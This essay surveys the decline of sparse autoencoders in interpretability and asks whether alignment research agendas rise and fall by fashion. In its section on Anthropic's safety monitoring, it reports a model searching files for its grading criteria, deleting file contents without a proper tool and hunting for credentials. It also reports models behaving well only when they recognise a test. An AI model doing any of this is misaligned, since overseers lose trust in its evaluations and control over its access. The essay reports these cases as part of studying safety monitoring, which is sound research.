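Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by using the first feature at strength 1.2 and the second at 1.6, or by using the third alone at strength 2. Training penalizes the total strength, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it favors the single feature. This is true even if the language model doesn't use that feature's direction, and much of the later dispute is about whether language models use the directions that SAEs find.

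Real SAEs are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 500 million pieces of text. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which roughly 80 to 320 could be active at once. To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common. They can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes.

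### Why expectations were high

The *linear probe* is an older and simpler tool. To detect angry messages, for example, a researcher collects messages labelled angry or not angry and trains a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. This takes little computation, but it can find only what the researcher thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal concepts that nobody expected.

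The first results were encouraging. In 2023, two groups trained SAEs on small models and found features for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, later realized that many of his colleagues in the field had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety". This would mean checking that nothing a model represents is dangerous, which requires a complete and accurate list of its features.

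Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers couldn't check an SAE's features against it. They mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, concedes that the team learned little in the first six months of this work about whether SAEs would give an interpretable picture of any activation. Lower reconstruction error is better, but the team had no way to infer from it what SAEs could do.

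Few studies had tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found only a few cases of SAEs helping with a real task. Each was a detailed study of one example, and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour. They knew of only two negative results. A feature that responds to DNA sequences is striking, but it is weak evidence that SAEs will outperform other methods on practical tasks.

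### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something useful possible. In a test published in 2025, they tried to detect requests made with harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 *out-of-distribution* examples, which came from different sources than the training set. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

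The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar examples, with about a 0.999 chance of rating a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Those with about 20 features did well on examples like the ones in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Because the SAEs had been trained on few conversations, Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

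Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost less than 0.002 on examples similar to the training set but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from less than one in a thousand to about one in twenty. This suggests that part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar requests.

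This test left SAEs little room to win, since no method can score much above 0.999. It could still have shown them coming close, which the team had said in advance would count in SAEs' favour. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that they tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs. They had used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had then removed these differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse.

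Smith and colleagues leave open why SAEs failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many smaller concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it. In either case, a company that only wants to catch harmful requests should use the probe.

### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues presented a broader comparison at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Many of the tasks were hard, which gave SAEs more room to show an advantage than they had in the DeepMind test.

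Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods. For each task, this hypothetical practitioner chooses a method using a validation set and then applies it to fresh data. The researchers asked whether the practitioner would do better with SAE probes as an additional option. This comparison avoids the bias that arises when someone trains many SAE probes and reports only the best one, which may have done well by luck.

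With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance when the choice is noisy. If a standard method would score 0.90 on fresh data and an SAE probe 0.88, the SAE probe may still score higher on a small validation set, and choosing it then lowers the score on fresh data by 0.02.

SAEs seemed more likely to help in difficult conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested them with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and deliberately corrupted labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as data in another language, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression, a linear probe.

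Some apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when researchers compared them with better alternatives. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes could benefit from combining information across a whole passage, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from ordinary probes designed to do the same. SAE features could also reveal bad data, but so could simpler methods. In one case, an SAE feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, many of which were wrong.

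The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, worked on both. Both men had also helped to develop widely used types of SAE, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as the work of rivals.

### Whether these were the right tests

Marks objected that probing does not test the main claim about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier that uses a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought this was worth finding out, but he had never seen strong reasons to expect that they would.

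The objection is persuasive against any single probing result. The DeepMind researchers replied that they had changed their minds because of more than one result. Other teams had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and most of the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The researchers argued that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were a great advance. They also thought the size of the gap mattered, because they would have been content if SAEs had come a close second.

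Marks added that losing to a linear probe should often count against interpretability as a whole. Someone who uses a probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works, so if the probe is good enough, the task didn't require understanding the model. He expected interpretability to be more useful where suitable labelled data is hard to get. In earlier work, he and others had removed the influence of gender from a classifier that read people's biographies, without any data that separated gender from occupation. But someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive.

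### SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features, so they did not have to choose a practical task. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. They gave four types of SAE the right number of features and level of sparsity, which no one studying a real model would know.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. How many features an SAE misses therefore depends heavily on its type, but accurately rebuilding the activations is clearly poor evidence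 that it has found the right ones. When frequencies were unequal, almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. This is a particular problem for safety, because the signs of deception that researchers most want to find are presumably rare.

In real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. The constrained versions scored about as well on the standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well another model's descriptions of features predicted when those features would be active, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit particular facts.

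Training could still change these constrained SAEs considerably, however. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained by one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. So training does accomplish something, though the usual scores exaggerate how much.

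Fixed random directions matched a fully trained SAE on one test, which measures how well the best single feature detects a concept. Among tens of thousands of features, some will align with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself.

### The pragmatic turn

Before "Sanity Checks" appeared, the DeepMind team had decided to do less fundamental SAE research, a change Smith and colleagues announced with their 2025 results. They speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs and doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability soon, if ever. But they did not think SAEs useless and planned to keep them as one tool among several.

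In December 2025 the team widened this into a general approach called pragmatic interpretability, giving up the aim of near-complete reverse-engineering. It now recommends that a project start from a goal that matters for safety and find a *proxy task*, which researchers can measure on today's models and which indicates progress towards the goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if those fail. For open-ended exploration, the team suggests a limit of about two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that would confirm their findings.

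Its main example comes from Anthropic's standard tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to show no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognized that it was being tested. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team points out that despite all the work put into SAEs, they did not beat this method, which needed only one pair of prompts.

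In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

The team acknowledges that some important discoveries come from research with no practical test planned, and its members disagree about how much of this research to do. A two-week limit could easily end a project that needed two years. But the team believes that most researchers in the field already favour work driven by curiosity, and that a small shift toward practical tests would therefore help.

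### What SAEs are still good for

Anthropic continued to use SAEs on its most capable models. It listed SAE features among the practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6, and used them on a larger scale in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified features related to concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. During training, they regularly sampled records of what the model did and flagged those in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

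In one real incident found this way, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on. In another, the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, and a feature related to guilt became active as it considered doing this.

The features' labels can mislead. The model did not necessarily feel guilt, and strengthening a feature doesn't always produce more of the behaviour it is named for. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened an "unsafe and risky code" feature in a case where the model had been searching for passwords and similar credentials, the model searched less because it refused to continue more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer generated the idea. Changes in the features also did not explain very well how training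 had altered the model's behaviour, and in some cases a simple text search of the training data was more informative.

The monitoring shows that SAEs can be useful in a serious safety assessment, but not that they were the best tool for it. The researchers mostly chose the concepts in advance and found the matching features from pairs of contrasting examples. Such pairs can also train a linear probe, and probes had done better on similar tasks. The stronger argument for SAEs is that one trained SAE supplies thousands of features at once, so researchers can return to a strange incident and check which other features were active without collecting new examples for each idea.

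### SAEs in late 2026

Research on SAEs has continued. In October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, many from the same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend a well-tuned probe for detecting a known concept and simple changes to the activations for controlling a model's output. They favor an SAE when researchers need a reusable set of features for discovery or for comparing many questions.

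One comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues review tested two similar ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Changing the activations directly scored 84.5, while working through SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an SAE's apparent benefit can depend on the wording of a prompt. In one study of movie-review sentiment, the gain was 37 points with one template and 3 with another.

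Newer methods now compete with SAEs at discovery, which had been the best argument for using them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the two train together. The descriptions are easier to read than thousands of labelled features, but they can include invented details. Kantamneni, a joint first author, had earlier run tests that did much to lower expectations of SAEs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on this method to analyse the model's internal states.

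Some researchers also question the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known examples of muddled neurons came from an old image model, and he blames its design and the weak tools of the time. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extend the argument to language models. If they are right, researchers can study the original network directly and have much less need for SAEs.

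Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He and his co-authors work for Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the claim is only weeks old and should be compared with simple methods sooner than SAEs were.

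Anthropic's team has also moved towards near-term uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and that over the past year it had turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and a worry that models' written reasoning reveals less of their thinking than it used to. These are reasons to do more interpretability work of a practical kind, and they would apply even if SAEs had done better in 2025.

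### Did results or novelty drive the decline?

The rise of SAEs looks partly like a management fashion. Researchers spent more than a year building bigger and more accurate SAEs before many of them asked whether a linear probe could do the same tasks. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute to train, so the comparison could have come much earlier.

The decline looks more like learning than fashion. The main negative results came before DeepMind's decision or together with it, and some came from people who had invested heavily in the method. The DeepMind team published its failures in detail, unlike the managers in Zbaracki's study of TQM, who passed on their successes and kept quiet about failures. The team also dropped SAEs selectively, which it would have had no reason to do if it were merely tired of them. It turned to simpler methods for known concepts but still recommended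 SAEs for exploration, in line with the test results.

At the same time, Smith and colleagues were planning to study two new subjects, models that reason at length before they answer and models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. They later named more interesting model behaviour as one reason for their change of direction. That behaviour might have drawn some people to these subjects even if SAEs had done well. The team says that without the practical tests it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence, but this is its own account, written after the decision.

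## Whether alignment research agendas rise and fall by fashion

Researchers could easily compare sparse autoencoders with an older tool, which is an unusual advantage for an alignment agenda. Other agendas have grown or shrunk without such a test, and fashion may have influenced them more.

### Fashion among researchers

Abrahamson took scientific progress as his model for the norms of progress that managers face. If these norms create a market for new management techniques, they might also create one for new research topics.

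*The constant causes of never-ending faddishness in the behavioral and social sciences* (Starbuck, 2009) describes researchers who are disappointed with their current concepts and methods and take up new ones, which disappoint them in turn. In Starbuck's view, they can't agree on what effective research looks like, so they both jump from idea to idea and cling to unproductive ones. An agenda can therefore last without being good. His argument also suggests that fashion in alignment research should matter most where nobody knows what failure would look like, and least where a simple experiment can show that an idea fails.

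In a reply titled *Necessary conditions for the study of fads and fashions in science*, Abrahamson (2009) insisted that anyone who makes such claims must define science and scientific fads or fashions, and say what makes a fad or fashion likely. If the definition of a management fashion carries over to research, an alignment agenda is a fashion when promoters spread a short-lived shared belief that it is the way forward. A fall in the number of papers is not enough to show this, because researchers should leave a topic when they have solved it, when it has failed, or when a more urgent problem appears.

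Researchers also have practical reasons to gather around a named idea. A journal article has to be new enough to publish and familiar enough for reviewers to judge. Bort and Schiller-Merkens (2011), in *Reducing Uncertainty in Scholarly Publishing*, argue that a named concept meets both demands with much less work than a new theory. They traced concepts in organization studies from 1960 to 2008 and found that a growing number of articles were built around them, especially those that suited the field's dominant, statistical style of research. This is close to what Sapir called adventurous safety. For example, a doctoral student who designs a slightly better sparse autoencoder is doing new work of a kind that reviewers already know.

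Bort and Kieser (2011), in *Fashion in organization theory*, studied how theoretical concepts spread among organization scholars. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) applied Abrahamson's theory to information systems and found fashions in both research and practice. AI researchers can often run an experiment in days, while a comparable one would take an organization scholar years, so they may be less prone to fashion than researchers in either field.

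### Shares of a growing field

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how little AI safety research deals with racism, has the best available counts of alignment topics. The study used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A first pass picked out possible safety and ethics papers, and a second, with more detailed instructions, confirmed 2,182 as safety papers and gave each a main subject.

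*Agent foundations*, the theoretical study of how an idealized reasoner or decision-maker would behave, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, compared with 1,282 in 2025. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers of papers.

| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 |
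|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| Attacks, defences, control of capabilities and threat assessment | 18% | 60% | 6 | 770 |

The number of papers did not fall in either interpretability or agent foundations. Interpretability had about 22 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and its share fell only because work on attacking and constraining models grew even faster. Agent foundations stayed about the same size while the field around it grew rapidly. A small group of theorists could have continued as before while nearly all newcomers chose other topics.

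The conferences also grew, from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. As a share of all accepted papers, interpretability rose from about 0.3% to 2.1%, while agent foundations fell from about 0.09% to 0.04%. So agent foundations declined within AI research as a whole, but only by about half, compared with a 97% fall in its share of safety papers.

The early figures are also sensitive to small errors. If the language model put three papers from 2020 under the wrong heading, a subject's share would change by nine percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. The least reliable label in the study was whether a paper was about safety at all. A second language model agreed with the first 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most candidate papers were judged to be about safety.

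Main conference tracks also leave out much alignment research. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers mainly about *scheming*, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals, and two about *control*, which seeks to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Both subjects are far more prominent on alignment forums. Agent foundations is probably undercounted too, since its researchers have long published on forums, and a move from conferences to forums would look like a decline in these counts.

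A subtler problem is that Silva and Oduro adapted their list of subjects from research agendas published in 2025, so an agenda that had been abandoned by then has no heading of its own. Denrell and Kovács warned that researchers who study only famous concepts get a distorted picture of popularity. This list distorts the picture in the opposite direction, because it is most likely to miss the agendas that were most likely to have been short-lived fashions.

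### How fast AI topics fade

AI topics seem to fade much faster than management concepts in a study by Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*. Their system covers 13,388 papers from May 2023 to April 2026 that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had singled out as notable. These are about 2–3% of the papers on arXiv, the server where most AI research first appears. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels. For every topic with at least 15 papers, Du and colleagues calculated its share of all the labels each month:

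share in month t = papers on the topic in month t / all topic labels in month t

The median topic reached its highest share eight months after it first appeared, then fell to half that share within a month. Articles on quality circles took about three years to fall from their peak to their starting level.

The one-month figure probably reflects how the peak is defined more than how researchers behave. The peak is a topic's single best month, which for a small topic depends a lot on chance. Suppose a topic's popularity stays constant at an average of two papers a month for 35 months, with only random variation. Its best month will usually have five or six papers. The next month then has about a three in four chance of having half as many or fewer, so the topic will usually seem to lose half its popularity within a month.

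Most topics in the data are small enough for this to matter. With three labels per paper and 6,673 topics, the average topic has about six papers, and many of the topics that pass the threshold of 15 must be close to it. A topic with 40 papers a month would almost never halve by chance. Some larger or more practical topics faded more slowly. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, took seven months to halve, and research on making models cheaper to run took four.

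The slow rise is equally hard to interpret. If a topic's popularity is steady for 17 months, any of those months could be its peak by chance, and the median time from first appearance to peak would be eight months even though its popularity never rose. Averaging each topic over three months before looking for a peak would reduce both problems. Until someone does this, the contrast between a slow rise and a sudden fall is weak evidence of fashion.

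Du and colleagues also used fixed rules to place topics on Gartner's hype cycle, and put mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, on the "plateau of productivity". The rules assign the plateau to any topic that fits none of the other phases, so the placement doesn't show that the research is useful. But the rules would have put a topic in the trough or on the slope if its recent three-month average was below 65% of its best month, so mechanistic interpretability must have been at or above that level. Chance tends to inflate the best month and so lower this ratio, which makes the result fairly good evidence that interest held up into early 2026. By then Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from SAEs, one method within the agenda. The method had lost favour while the broader label remained popular, much as American managers gave up quality circles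 but stayed interested in quality.

The same data provide better evidence that novelty attracts attention. Du and colleagues scored each paper by how rarely its topics occur together, and the papers with the most unusual combinations received about twice the median number of upvotes. But an upvote takes a second, and readers can give one before anyone has tried to reproduce the result. These data don't cover how researchers choose a topic to work on for the next two years.

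### Labs, funders, training programmes and forums

Alignment research may have its own fashion setters. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 Transformer report based on interviews with researchers, describes how the field built its own system for training people, paying them and publishing their work, largely outside universities.

AI companies have the most advanced models and some of the best-paid jobs, so the topics they choose influence the field. They also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mainly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is an example of the selection stage in Abrahamson's theory, where a topic can become scarce without any researcher losing interest in it.

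Much of the money outside the companies comes from a small circle of donors. The largest that Transformer discusses is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. Donors in the same circle pay for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Such a programme can quickly increase the number of people working on an agenda, because newcomers tend to start on whatever their mentors are doing.

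Funders don't necessarily produce short-lived fashions. Bort and Schiller-Merkens recount that in the early years of organization studies, the Ford Foundation made its grants conditional on methods such as statistics and hypothesis testing. That style of research still dominated the field half a century later. Perkmann and Spicer argue that certain kinds of support help a practice outlast its fashion, and a funder with steady preferences may give a research style such support.

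Researchers post their findings on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum within days, while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Forum posts can also include failures and raw data, so readers see the evidence behind a choice of topic as well as the choice itself. In the cascade models, pooling evidence this way prevents many mistakes.

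That benefit depends on each person having separate evidence. Transformer describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often work together, live together and date one another. If ten researchers back an agenda because they all learned it from the same mentor, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. A team of critics quoted in the report makes this complaint about research on scheming, where a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers. The critics compare it with 1970s research on teaching apes language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

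Mechanistic interpretability has drawn the most explicit accusation of being a fashion. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. This nearly restates Abrahamson's theory, with a company and its allies as the fashion setters. Hendrycks has promoted a rival approach to understanding models, so he is not a neutral observer. His explanation is also hard to tell apart from a more innocent one, that Anthropic's leaders and many other people found the same early results persuasive.

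Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. In the strictest, a mechanistic explanation has to show what causes what inside a model. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The third use refers to a particular community, which grew up around alignment research and apart from the older interpretability research in language processing. The fourth refers to interpretability in general. The word therefore has a great deal of what management fashion theory calls interpretative viability, meaning that different people can read it in different ways.

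Transformer reports complaints that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" methods that language researchers already had. Some of those language researchers have nevertheless adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe jokingly explain that students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." A researcher who studied model internals in 2018 and does the same today under the new name would add to the count of "mechanistic" papers without having changed their work. Because the label is so loose, growth in that count overstates the growth of the research, just as the spread of the name "total quality management" overstated the spread of its methods.

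None of this evidence establishes that promoters came first. For TQM, researchers could compare when consultants began selling it with when companies wanted it. A comparable study of alignment would need the dates when funders and mentors began to favour an agenda and when independent researchers took it up.

### Amplification, debate and reward modeling

Three proposals from 2018 show how a name can fade while a related practice spreads. All three tried to solve *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

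They built on a simpler method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A person compares two things a model has done and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices, usually through this formula:

chance that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The first model then trains to produce outputs that score highly. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The method works only as well as the person can judge the outputs, and few people can tell whether a long computer program contains a hidden flaw.

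Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano developed at OpenAI, breaks hard questions into easier ones. A person answers a hard question by splitting it among several copies of the current model. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the improved model on harder questions. If each question splits into three in each of four rounds, the final answer depends on 81 simple ones. A main worry is that errors build up. If each simple answer is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, all 81 will be right only 44% of the time, so the method needs a way to catch mistakes as it goes.

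In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who won. Its supporters hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If so, a judge who could not have found the right answer alone may still recognize it when an opponent points out the flaw in the wrong one. Language models in 2018 could not argue well enough to test this, so Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge, which was a simple classifier. The judge identified 89% of the digits, compared with 59% when it saw six random pixels.

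*Recursive reward modeling*, from Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, keeps the reward model but gives the person AI assistants to help judge the model's work. Someone training a model to write novels might use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to check it for contradictions. People train each assistant by the same method, on a task that is easier to judge than novel writing.

RLHF became a standard step in making chatbots, while the three more ambitious names spread much less. Silva and Oduro give none of the three its own heading in their counts, and they count 113 papers over six years for all work on scalable oversight, about 5% of safety papers. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 people at AI companies were working on what it calls iterative alignment, improving models by optimizing their output. RLHF is the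 best-known technique of this kind.

Parts of the ambitious proposals survived under other descriptions. In 2021 an OpenAI team trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short sections, then those summaries, which is close to how amplification splits up a task. Companies also train models to criticize other models' answers so that people can judge them better, much as in the recursive reward modeling proposal. A search for "iterated amplification" would miss both. This fits Benders and Van Veen's expectation that pieces of a practice will outlast its original name.

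A harsher interpretation is that the ambitious proposals helped to present product development as safety research. RLHF was supposed to be the first step towards supervising systems that people can't judge, but once companies had taken that step and got a better product, they had much less commercial reason to take the next one. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that the usual distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable is confused. He preferred to classify research partly by whether it addresses a model's worst possible behaviour or only its average behaviour. Arb Research sorts agendas in a similar way, and classes work on better human preference data as engineering aimed at the average case. By that standard, companies adopted the part of the agenda least concerned with the original worry.

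Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never thought RLHF would be enough for very capable systems, because people can't always evaluate the consequences of a model's actions and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to misbehave. But he argued that having people evaluate a model's actions was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers could hardly study assisted evaluation before unassisted evaluation worked. He also responded to the charge that RLHF had accelerated AI development by making chatbots profitable. He thought the effect was small, because companies could have got much of the same benefit in other ways, such as training models to imitate good examples.

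His argument explains why RLHF came first but not why so much less effort went into what was meant to follow. Fashion and commercial interest are possible reasons. Another is that until recently the models were too weak for the later steps, and the history of debate supports this explanation. Six years after the experiment with digits, Akbir Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which two language models argued about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The idea was no longer new, but researchers returned to it once they had models that could argue.

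Even the term RLHF has become less prominent. Du and colleagues found it in about a quarter of reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024. By early 2025, GRPO, a newer training algorithm, appeared in about 65% of them. The two terms describe different parts of the process, so this shift doesn't show that researchers abandoned human feedback. GRPO adjusts a model once its answers have scores, which can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Part of the change is real, because automatic checks did become much more popular for training models to reason. But they are of little use for judging whether a reply is tactful, and companies still need someone's opinion for that.

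### What language models changed

The strongest alternative explanation to fashion is that language models changed which problems researchers could study. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, and the share of all papers grew from under 4% to about 19% in three years. Some older subjects did not grow over the same period. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

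Safety research changed at about the same time. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers from 2023 and 580 from 2024, and they link the new mix of subjects to the deployment of chatbots. Researchers can't test a defence against malicious prompts until a system exists that takes prompts. Once millions of people used such systems, companies also needed the defences. This resembles a response to a performance gap more than a fashion. If so, the work should continue for as long as people keep getting past the defences.

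Agent foundations gained much less from language models. Its researchers ask how an ideal agent should reason, and a chatbot is at best a loose approximation of one. In 2020 a newcomer to alignment had few advanced systems to experiment on, so theory was a sensible choice. By 2025 a newcomer could download a model and have a result within a week. This would explain why agent foundations stayed the same size while other subjects grew, even if no one had decided that it was out of date. But if the most serious problems arise only in systems much more capable than today's, researchers who study what they can measure may neglect them, even though each has good reasons for choosing that work.

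Some new agendas started with a surprising result. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it deceptive and harmful in unrelated situations. Arb Research describes this as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of further work. The finding's novelty may have drawn people in, but other teams could also try to reproduce it on models they already had, which promotion cannot guarantee.

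The language-model explanation also has a weakness, because it is easy to claim that any subject that grew must have been easy to study. Language models gave interpretability researchers far more to investigate, and anyone can examine the inside of a fully released model, yet interpretability's share of safety papers fell. Stronger commercial demand for defences could explain this, but that is an explanation based on demand rather than feasibility.

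The rise of language models also can't explain choices between methods that work on the same models. For example, nothing about language models made SAEs a more obvious choice than linear probes in 2023. This fits Abrahamson's view that even when a problem is real, promoters still have room to supply a particular solution. Language models probably account for most of the broad shift from theory to experiment, but fashion can more easily influence which methods and names researchers choose.

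### The missing data

To find out how much room there is for fashion, researchers would first need yearly counts for individual agendas that include forum posts and workshop papers as well as conference papers. The counts should track work on an agenda separately from use of its name, so that a paper on splitting up tasks counts towards amplification even if it never uses the word. The list of agendas would have to come from an early date, such as 2018, before anyone knew which would last. Khanbayov and Kurban took a similar precaution when they fixed their rules for spotting a coming boom on data from 2017 to 2021, then tested them on booms from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics the rules flagged, 27% went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of topics overall.

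Counts of papers also can't show whether anyone uses the results. Surveys gave at least a rough idea of whether firms used quality circles. For alignment research, recording which methods AI companies relied on in their published safety assessments of models would come closer to measuring use, although companies choose what to disclose.

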